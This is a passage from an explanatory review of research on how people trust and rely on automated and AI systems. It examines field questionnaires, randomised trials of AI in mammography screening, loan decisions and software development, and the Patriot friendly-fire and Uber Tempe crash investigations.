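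The researchers collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a table-top exercise to live firing with armed drones and a weaponised four-legged robot. Unplanned equipment failures ended one exercise after all three drones broke, and allowed only four of six soldiers to complete a round of practice with the robot.

The first version of the questionnaire did not work well. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer similarly, produced four groups. Three made sense and covered whether the system follows the plan and functions, whether it is negligent or dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust, but their results ran opposite to the expected direction. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire may not clearly measure trust, and partly blame confusing questions and questions that asked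 two things at once.

Relevant items therefore do not guarantee a good measure. They also make comparison with laboratory research harder, since a student has no basis for judging whether a robot would give proper covering fire. A researcher could add a few general items so that soldiers and students answer some of the same questions.

### Why answers at work can mislead

Operators who agree to take part may differ from those who don't. Koltai and colleagues recruited test pilots with help from well-connected people in the test community, and they acknowledge that pilots who had worked on Auto-GCAS may have viewed it too favourably. One co-author, Mark Skoog of NASA, had written about the collision-avoidance technology. The later study of operational pilots is better evidence on this point because most of its participants had not helped develop the system.

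Loyalty can also affect what people say. A pilot who answers an Air Force laboratory's questions about an Air Force system may hesitate to criticise it or to admit that she needs it. These tendencies bias reported trust in opposite directions, so researchers can't assume that true trust is a little lower than reported trust.

People have a particular reason not to report misuse. The designers of Auto-GCAS did not want it to change how pilots fly, but three of the 15 test pilots said it would, and one reported that he had been more comfortable flying lower because of it. Others may have done the same without saying so.

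Faulty memory can also distort answers. The test pilots rated their initial and current trust on the same occasion, in some cases after years with the system. A pilot who now trusts it may remember her early doubts as greater than they were, because that makes a better story of learning from experience. The researchers also found pilots who believed they had flown Auto-GCAS when they had flown a different system. Annual surveys avoid the first problem if the same people answer each time, but respondents could still misidentify the system they used.

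Finally, stated trust may not match behaviour, as in the US Army's simulator study of aviators. With Auto-GCAS, a pilot who distrusts the system may leave it on because her unit requires it, and one who trusts it may have orders to switch it off. Two pilots may also both rate their trust at 7 when one flies as she always did and the other now flies 50 feet lower. That difference matters most for safety, and it would show up only if their altitude were recorded.

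## Randomised trials in working organisations

To find out whether Auto-GCAS makes pilots fly lower, an air force could switch it on for a random half of flights and record the altitude of every flight. The other half would fly without a system that has saved lives, which is hard to defend once people believe it works. A trial is easier to justify while an organisation is still deciding whether to adopt a system.

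People in observational studies, such as the signallers whom Balfe and colleagues watched, usually decide for themselves how much to depend on a system. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people at random to work with or without it. If the groups are large, they will have about the same experience, workload and motivation. A trial therefore combines the main strength of a laboratory experiment with real working conditions.

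A trial usually measures the combined effect of everything the organisation changed. Suppose a hospital installs an alert for blood poisoning on randomly chosen wards, and fewer patients die there. Nurses may have trusted the alert and acted on it. But the hospital may also have hired someone to answer the alerts, or the software may have ordered blood tests before anyone read them. The hospital needs only the total effect to decide whether to keep the system. A researcher studying trust needs to know how much of that effect came from the nurses' response, and can't work this out from the total alone.

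### Older computer aids for reading mammograms

Computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, predates the AI systems that hospitals now test. Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reports that Stephen Taplin and colleagues studied its effect on 19 radiologists. Each radiologist read 341 mammograms with and without the software, in sessions six months apart. Two-thirds of the women had developed cancer within two years, so cancer was almost a hundred times as common as in ordinary screening.

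The software made no overall difference to the share of cancers the radiologists found. Of the cancers that appeared within a year, they found 63.2 per cent without it and 62 per cent with it. They became slightly better at recognising healthy women when they used it.

The average combines different results for cancers that the software marked and those it didn't. Radiologists found 82.7 per cent of the marked cancers without the software and 83.1 per cent with it. For unmarked cancers, the share fell from 37.4 to 30.1 per cent. Using the software therefore caused radiologists to miss about seven in every 100 unmarked cancers, a form of automation bias known as omission error. Taplin thought the radiologists might have been deferring to the software.

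If these figures are accurate, the software would have to mark about 95 per cent of cancers for the gain on marked ones to offset the loss on unmarked ones. The gain of 0.4 points is too small to distinguish from chance, so 95 per cent is only a rough guide.

It is uncertain whether radiologists make as many of these errors in a clinic, given the "laboratory effect", but they would have little opportunity to learn from them. At seven cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year reads about 35 from women with cancer. If the software leaves a fifth of those cancers unmarked, she encounters about seven unmarked cancers a year, and she learns that she missed one only if it is found later.

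Clinics that bought the software may differ from those that did not in their staff, equipment and patients, so comparing the two groups would not answer the question.

### The Swedish screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomised 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Half received standard screening, in which two radiologists read each examination. For the other half, an AI system analysed the images first. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

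Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe an AI system that sorted the examinations and marked findings. It gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also flagged the 1 per cent of examinations with the highest risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

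For risk scores of 8 and above, the system marked suspicious areas on the image. The marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were supposed to turn them on only after reading the case themselves, but they could see the risk score from the start.

The final results appeared in the *Lancet* in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years. The table combines these results with the earlier ones from Hernström and colleagues and the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

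| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI system reduced readings by 44 per cent, from about 2.1 per woman to 1.2. The trial's main purpose was to check that this reduction did not make screening less safe. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20 per cent or more. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the system met this criterion.

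Lund University announced 12 per cent fewer interval cancers. That is true of the women in the trial, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance about four times in ten if the two methods were equally good. The trial is strong evidence that the new method is not much worse on this measure, but only weak evidence that it is better.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = .031) but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the proportion of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so it can rise when screening finds more cancers even if interval cancers barely fall. It was 338 out of 420 with AI support and 262 out of 355 without it. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, there would be about 33 fewer interval cancers.

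Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have appeared as interval cancers. Some would have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm. Finding the additional cancers early may still benefit the women. According to Hernström and colleagues, most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the AI group had no increase in the low-grade early cancers that are least likely to become dangerous.

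### Why MASAI does not settle the question of automation bias

MASAI's main results combine the cases in which the AI system was wrong, where automation bias could do harm, with the much larger number in which the system was right. Suppose 40 of the 420 cancers in the AI group had a low risk score, and this score led radiologists to find 16 of them instead of 20. Automation bias would then have caused four missed cancers, too few to notice in a total that rose by 76.

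A higher miss rate among cancers with low scores would also not prove that radiologists trusted the score too much. These examinations had one reader instead of two, so some cancers would be missed that a second reader might have caught. Similarly, a radiologist who recalled a woman with a score in the top 1 per cent may have been following instructions rather than trusting the score.

The trial's success is also compatible with much uncritical agreement, because people who accept an AI system's advice without thinking will do well on average if the system is usually right. The trial cannot refute experiments in which radiologists followed wrong advice, partly because hiding the marks until the end of a reading may have prevented that mistake.

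Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the AI system's results from the radiologists so that they could not influence the first readings. A high AI score sent an examination to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had selected it, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple* reports that one radiologist plus the AI system found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4 per cent fewer women.

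An AI system can thus improve screening without radiologists having to trust it. To measure how radiologists respond to the system's score, a trial would have to use the system to sort all examinations in the same way, but show radiologists the score for only a random half.

### When loan officers and bankers override advice

Experiments in finance have come closer to measuring how people respond to individual recommendations. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Tian Lu of Arizona State University studied loan officers who decided on applications with an algorithm's help. He showed some officers the main reasons behind each recommendation and withheld them from others.

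Lu explained the findings in a 2026 ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The algorithm was highly accurate, so following it was usually the right choice, and officers who disagreed too often made worse decisions. Officers improved on it in a few cases, mostly ones where its reasons seemed to contradict one another. Seeing the reasons made officers' overrides more accurate but not much more frequent.

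According to Lu, the officers and the algorithm together wrongly rejected fewer applicants without approving significantly more who later defaulted. Wrong rejections are hard to count because a lender normally never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Lu gave no effect sizes in the interview, so it is better evidence for his account of when overrides help than for any estimate of how much they help.

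Lu had already run a separate experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Lu and Zhang report in *1 + 1 > 2?* that the company's human evaluators made better decisions when they had both a large amount of information about applicants and explanations from the machine.

In the other main experiment, at a large German savings bank, overrides brought no benefit. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, asked 27 experienced bankers to assess ten personal loans each. They rated each loan's risk and recommended whether customers should invest in it. They then saw an AI system's risk rating and could revise both answers. The researchers withheld the system's own recommendation to encourage the bankers to think critically about its rating.

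After seeing the system's rating, the bankers moved closer to it, but their final recommendation still differed from the system's in 30 per cent of cases. A loan either defaults or doesn't, so in each disagreement exactly one of them was right. The bankers' recommendations were on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the system's, a difference that was not statistically significant. In 100 cases, the banker would therefore have been right in 13 or 14 of the 30 disagreements, about as many as expected by chance, and the system in 16 or 17.

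The bankers had little basis for doing better, since they saw the same seven facts about each loan as the system did and none of its reasoning, whereas Lu's officers could at least look for contradictions. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in records of actual small-business loans, although it was not a trial. Loan officers added more to profits when they collected and used soft information (knowledge about a borrower that does not fit easily into a database), and less when they were mentally tired or averse to algorithms.

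Yang and colleagues then tested how customers respond to advice. They recruited 137 visitors to two branches of the bank, gave them 100 euros to invest or keep for each of ten loans, and analysed the decisions of 130. Customers decided once without advice and once with it. The researchers randomised whether the advice came from the AI system, from a banker working with it, or from the same banker-AI pair with the AI's role concealed.

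For four of the loans, the AI system and the banker-AI pair gave identical advice. Customers followed it in 79 per cent of cases when they believed a banker was involved and in 68 per cent when they believed it came from the AI system alone. Across all ten loans, Yang and colleagues estimate a difference of 15.5 percentage points. Concealing the AI system's role made no significant difference. Both sources were right about seven of the ten loans, so better advice does not explain why customers followed the banker more often. In a later online experiment, the researchers traced this preference mainly to emotional trust.

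Yang and colleagues also estimate that customers earned 45 per cent more when a banker was involved, but this probably overstates the benefit. They calculated the figure from the logarithms of the payoffs, which are very sensitive to total losses. If eight more decisions in every 100 ended with 100 euros instead of nothing, the same calculation would show a gain of about 45 per cent, even though the average payoff would rise by only eight euros.

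The bankers and customers were real, but other conditions resembled those of a laboratory. The bankers spent about ten minutes on loans whose outcomes the researchers already knew, and the customers risked money they had just received. The same is true of the study in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which the paper calls a field experiment. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés, but none of the recruiters would have to work with the people they chose.

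Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when their AI system is better, which could lead to worse decisions than they would make with a mediocre system. For example, a mediocre system might be wrong about 20 résumés in 100, and recruiters who check its work might catch half the errors, leaving ten. A better system might be wrong about only 12, but if recruiters stopped checking, all 12 errors would remain. According to Yang and colleagues, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters made poorer choices when they trusted a high-performing system too much.

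### Developers who felt faster but were slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which 16 software developers did work they would have done anyway. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided for each task whether they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average.

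Tasks took the developers 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (95 per cent confidence interval: 2 to 39 per cent). Before the tasks, they had expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20 per cent. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

Earlier experiments with artificial tasks found that AI made developers 21 and 56 per cent faster. In one of them, developers wrote a very basic web server, a task that Becker and colleagues consider unlike most software work and probably similar to the AI system's training data. In Becker and colleagues' own trial, which used real work, AI slowed developers down, but the developers, projects and AI tools also differed from those in the earlier experiments. Becker and colleagues found signs that the developers' knowledge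 of their own code and the size of the projects contributed to the slowdown. They expect that AI could save considerable time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

The developers could choose whether to use AI tools in tasks where they were allowed, and they did so in about five of every six recorded tasks. This may partly reflect poor calibration, since they still believed after months of use that the tools saved time. But their rate of use does not measure overestimation alone, because some of them said that working with AI took less effort, and a person may reasonably accept a slower method because it is easier.

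Becker and colleagues defined each task before deciding whether the developer could use AI for it. This let them avoid judging speed by the amount of code written, which would have been misleading because the developers wrote 47 per cent more lines per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed. Interviews or a questionnaire would also have given the wrong answer about speed.

These results are for tools from the first half of 2025. That August, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and METR (2026) reports results for more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI (95 per cent confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new developers took an estimated 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Neither result is statistically significant on its own.

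METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing from the trial. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they withheld some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to persuade people to work without AI.

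Withholding tasks from a trial can bias its result even when the remaining tasks are assigned at random. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for 50 of her 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 50. Using it for all 100 would save her 25 per cent of her time. If she withholds 20 of the tasks where it helps, the trial covers only the other 80 and shows a saving of about 19 per cent.

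Task times had also become difficult to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent completed a task, or ran several agents at once, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

METR is therefore considering other designs. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to work without AI, but they would show less about long-term use. Giving everyone the same tasks stops developers from choosing their tasks but makes the work less realistic. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing removes the temptation to withhold particular tasks, but even more people may refuse to take part, and the estimate becomes less precise.

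Without a trial, researchers must rely on stronger assumptions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and notes that others at METR disagree with him. The longer code in METR's first trial is a reason to doubt that assumption.

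### Why a trial may not match ordinary use

Contamination occurs when a treatment affects the control group. In MASAI, the same 16 radiologists read examinations for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to work on. If they learned to recognise subtle cancers from the AI marks, they would also have found more cancers without AI, and the trial would underestimate the benefit. If using AI made them less careful without it, the trial would overestimate the benefit. Suppose they found 5.4 cancers per 1,000 women unaided before the trial but only 5.0 during it. The AI group's 6.4 would then be 28 per cent above the control group's rate, but only 19 per cent above the rate before the trial.

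Assigning each radiologist permanently to one method would prevent this, but would leave only eight people in each group, and one exceptionally good reader could change the result. Developers in METR's trials also worked both with and without AI, so those trials have the same weakness. One participant in the second trial compared working without AI again to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. A developer who is out of practice will be slower without AI than before, which makes AI look better. At the savings bank, the danger was that customers would talk to one another, and the bank insisted that everyone in the same group receive identical advice.

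A new system can also affect people differently at first than it does later. Radiologists may check an unfamiliar AI system with special care, or may not yet know how to use it well. MASAI is better evidence about lasting use than most studies of trust, because it ran for 20 months and radiologists in the AI group averaged about 3,800 readings each. Comparing the first months with the last would show whether their behaviour changed. Becker and colleagues made a similar comparison and saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with the main coding tool. The German bankers' task took ten minutes, which is too short to show habits.

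The sites that agree to a trial may not be typical. Only 172 of the 106,106 women who came for screening declined to take part in MASAI, so the women represent their region well. The staff may be less representative, since 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience and two of the 16 were also among the researchers. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, adds in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that the trial tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country. The saving in work also depends on the Swedish practice of double reading, because a clinic where one radiologist reads each examination has no second reading to cut.

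Studies elsewhere, without random assignment, also found higher cancer detection with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations in Denmark after AI was introduced, and that in a German study of more than 460,000 women it was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without. But false positives fell by about a third in Denmark and hardly changed in Sweden, so a hospital can't assume that another country's results will apply to its own system and way of working.

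Finally, the system may be out of date before the results appear. MASAI enrolled its last participant in December 2022, and the main result came out three years later because interval cancers take time to develop. A hospital that buys the product now may well receive a newer version. The problem is worse in software, where METR's second trial began only months after the first ended and already involved different tools. Findings about how people judge their own work may last longer than findings about the tool. In 2026 some developers told METR that AI had made them much faster, and METR still treats such estimates as unreliable.

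## Accident investigations

Failures that kill people are usually too rare for a randomised trial to measure, and no researcher would deliberately cause one. After a fatal accident, however, official investigators collect sensor logs, video and witness statements. They can often reconstruct what an operator saw and did almost to the second, but they have much more difficulty establishing what she thought of the machine.

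### Two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks missiles and aircraft by radar and shoots them down. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, which the Army built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where it can more easily misidentify what it detects.

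In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types used worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

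The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The missile battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

After this accident, according to Hawley, Patriot units put their launchers on standby so that commanders could check again before the system fired. Then radar interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screen. The tactical director, the officer supervising several batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the Patriot missile hit a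 US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

### Did the crews trust the system too much?

The British inquiry found that the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them little about recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, also found that the Army trained operators to trust the software. The board considered this approach suitable for heavy missile attacks but not for a campaign with nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 friendly flights.

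Hawley concludes that the Army trusted Patriot naively and that over-reliance contributed to both accidents. This is an inference, since nobody measured the crews' trust. A crew that doubted the symbol might still have fired at the Tornado, because the rules allowed it and they could have died if they had waited. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators found that the crew had followed procedure and had not been negligent.

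It is also unclear how the crew depended on the system. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that they complied with a false signal. Hawley implies that the battery was in automatic mode, in which case the crew may simply have let the system proceed.

Overtrust explains the second accident even less well. The commanders had put the launchers on standby to keep the system from firing without a further check. The tactical director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what his order would do, and he could have made either mistake even if he distrusted Patriot completely.

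A system that looks very reliable can still be dangerous. If each of the 60 Patriot units had observed each of the 41,000 flights once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations. One error per million would then have produced two or three false targets, compared with nine real missiles. Of Patriot's 11 actual engagements, two, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

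On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo with an experimental system that did all the driving on mapped routes. A trained operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a detailed timeline.

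The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the vehicle's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they had programmed the system to wait one second before any emergency braking, without alerting the operator. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the experimental system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

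Video from inside the vehicle shows that the operator spent 34 per cent of the time it was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and back up about one second before. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

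The operator told investigators that her phone was in her purse and that she had been using the system's tablet. The tablet logged no input from her at that time. With only her account, investigators would have looked into a problem with the tablet instead of the phone.

The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode since her training. The system last handed back control about 19 minutes before the crash, and she complied promptly, taking over within three seconds of its alert. Her mistake was to rely on the absence of an alert, which was especially dangerous because Uber had designed the system not to issue one during the first second of an emergency.

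### What Uber's supervisors knew

Every Uber test vehicle had a camera facing the operator, so Uber could have found out that operators were not watching the road. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber had never reprimanded her and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

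About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each vehicle from two to one. The second operator had recorded unusual events, and could also have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and a lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and blamed all three on Uber's inadequate safety culture.

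The NTSB also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The video shows how little she monitored the road, but the phrase also implies that she stopped watching because the system performed well. She may instead have been bored, confident that nobody would check, or in the habit of using her phone in any car. She had put the phone in the console before the drive began.

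The NTSB supports its explanation of the Uber crash by citing laboratory research, including the complacency experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. The crash therefore can't independently confirm that experiment's findings. Recordings of the operator's earlier trips, if Uber had kept them, could have provided better evidence by showing whether she looked away more as she gained experience with the system.

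### Conditions that occurred together

Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the loss of the Tornado had no single cause. Both cases combined several conditions that experimenters usually vary one at a time.

| Condition | Patriot and the Tornado | Uber in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| How rare the event was | Nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 friendly flights in the campaign | 73 earlier trips on the route; 19 minutes since the system last handed back control |
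| Time to respond | About one minute | Two to four seconds for an attentive driver |
| What the system signalled | A missile that did not exist | Nothing until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Help from other people | No direct link to headquarters | No second operator |
| Training and supervision | Training to engage early and trust the system | Training to watch the road, but few checks |
| Other safeguards | Faulty IFF in the aircraft | Volvo's emergency braking switched off |

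Such conditions can matter much more in combination than separately. With a direct link to headquarters, the Patriot crew might have had time to ask about the Tornado in one minute. With ten minutes, they might have got an answer even through the neighbouring battery. An experiment that only shortened the time or only cut the link might therefore show little effect, although doing both could be disastrous.

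### Missing counts and hindsight

Investigators study cases where something went wrong, but they rarely know how often people behaved the same way without causing harm. Uber's vehicles had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If operators used their phones on one trip in 100, there was one death in about 500 such trips, but if they used them on half the trips, there was one in about 25,000. Uber's 18 known violations are little help in estimating how often operators used their phones, because supervisors seldom checked unless someone had reported a problem.

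The timeline is still strong evidence that looking away contributed to this crash, because an attentive driver would probably have had time to respond. But one crash can't show how dangerous such behaviour usually is or how many operators engage in it. The Patriot reports similarly omit the number of false targets at which crews decided not to fire.

Knowing the outcome can also make a decision look worse than it was. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 accident because he had not aborted the missile after launch. The board believed he had enough evidence to do so, but Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias. Similarly, the British inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited, but waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

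Some of the warnings came before the accidents, so they can't all be products of hindsight. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing acknowledging that exercises had already shown the system positively identifying too few aircraft. Hawley also warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. However, readers hear about his warning because it came true, and nobody has counted similar warnings about systems that later worked well.

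### Is complacency an explanation?

In *Human factors and folk models*, the safety researchers Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) use complacency as their main example of a label that seems to explain more than it does. They argue that such labels replace one broad term with another instead of breaking the problem down into measurable parts, that no evidence can prove them wrong, and that people apply them far beyond the situations in which they originated.

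One example illustrates the first two criticisms. Suppose an investigator says that an operator missed a failure because she was complacent, and his only evidence is that she missed it. Calling her complacent then restates that she missed the failure without explaining why. No outcome could contradict him either, because if she had caught the failure, he would have concluded that she was not complacent.

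Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending the related concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's understanding of what is happening around her). They argued that many experiments support these concepts, and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiological signals and ratings. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance, so a researcher need not infer an operator's state of mind from whether she succeeded.

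This reply works when someone has measured the operator's state or behaviour separately from the outcome. In the laboratory, the idea that constant reliability reduces monitoring led to a prediction that experiments could have disproved. In Tempe, the camera recorded the operator's glances, so investigators could have called her monitoring inadequate even if there had been no crash. The Patriot reports contain no comparable measure of how carefully the crews checked the system, so Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is much harder to answer in that case.

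A third view is that the whole system, rather than one person, loses awareness of the situation. *Broken components versus broken systems* defends this view in a later exchange with Dekker. It fits the Tornado case well, because others had a wider view of the airspace that the isolated crew lacked. Scott McCarthy's MIT thesis also analysed the Tornado accident, using a model for finding causes throughout a system. However, *The ironies of human factors* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) objects to the common view of people as components of a system. A systems account also needs evidence of which information failed to reach whom, because otherwise saying that "the system lost awareness" explains no more than saying that "the crew were complacent".

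### What accident reports are good for

The operator in the Tempe accident had at least three weeks of training, was paid for the work and was responsible for people's safety, yet she spent a third of the drive looking down. This one accident is enough to show that students with nothing at stake are not the only people who stop watching an automated system. She may still have been less likely to do so than a student, but a single accident can't show whether she was.

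Accident reports also suggest moderators to test. The Tempe case points to the presence of a second operator, the time since the system last needed help, and whether supervisors check recordings. The Patriot cases point to training with false targets, contact with headquarters, and how clearly the display shows what an order will do.

The changes an organisation makes after an accident seldom show which factor matters most. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each vehicle and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also lowered the top speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour and turned Volvo's emergency braking back on. Because Uber made these changes together, a fall in crashes would not show which one was responsible.

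The Army now teaches Patriot trainees to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 still occur in tests, especially when operators face situations they have not trained for.

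## How to test whether a laboratory finding holds in the field

Suppose a hospital uses software that warns its pharmacists about dangerous doses but occasionally fails to flag one. In a laboratory experiment, students overlooked 30 per cent of these unflagged doses when they worked with the software, but only 15 per cent of the same doses when they worked without it. The chief pharmacist wants to know whether her own staff also overlook more of these doses when they use the software.

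### From a finding to a prediction

A useful prediction has a direction and a size. In this case, pharmacists who have used the software for at least a year should overlook more of the dangerous doses that it fails to flag than they would without it, by about 15 percentage points. "The software makes people complacent" is too vague to test, because almost any result would fit it.

The researcher then lists the moderators on which the two settings differ. The students had no pharmacy training, used the software for an hour, saw it fail every few minutes and could not harm a patient. She should record the value of each moderator in both settings, because a description such as "more experienced" cannot be used in a calculation.

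Experience is the hardest of these to express as a number. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trust in automated vehicles* that researchers should count the different situations in which a person has seen the system work, rather than hours or miles. For example, a pharmacist who has used software to check 50,000 prescriptions for adults may still be a novice with it on a children's ward.

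Trust can change with repeated use. Walker and colleagues describe a road study of 15 first-time users of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. The participants drove the same route ten times in two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, so a single-session experiment would have measured it while it was still changing fast.

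The measure also has to mean the same thing in both settings. In the laboratory, anyone who approved a dangerous dose had missed it. A hospital pharmacist might approve the dose and then telephone the ward to correct it, and the researcher should not count that as a miss. Questionnaires also raise the problem of measurement invariance, and Walker and colleagues find that trust measures often lack objectivity, reliability and validity. Recording people's decisions on the same set of cases in both settings avoids much of this trouble.

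### Cheaper tests first

The researcher can vary several of the listed conditions in the laboratory before she disrupts work in a real pharmacy. Suppose the difference is 15 points when participants also answer a telephone, as they did in the original experiment, and 6 points when they don't. If the hospital's pharmacists answer the telephone during a third of their checks, the transport formula gives a new prediction of 15 × 1/3 + 6 × 2/3 = 9 points. She should also vary some conditions together, for example by making failures rare both with and without the telephone, because their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

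Next, pharmacists and some students do the task in a realistic copy of the hospital's system. If only pharmacists did it and the result differed from the original one, the researcher wouldn't know whether the people or the setting made the difference.

The simulation does not have to be realistic in every respect. *Appropriately Representing Military Tasks for Human-Machine Teaming Research* (Tossell, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes how the US Air Force Academy matches the realism of a task to the aim of the research. Its test environments range from robots in a laboratory to flight simulators and driving on real roads. By the same reasoning, a study of how interruptions affect pharmacists needs realistic telephone calls, but the room can look like any office.

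### Real operators, real tools and real consequences

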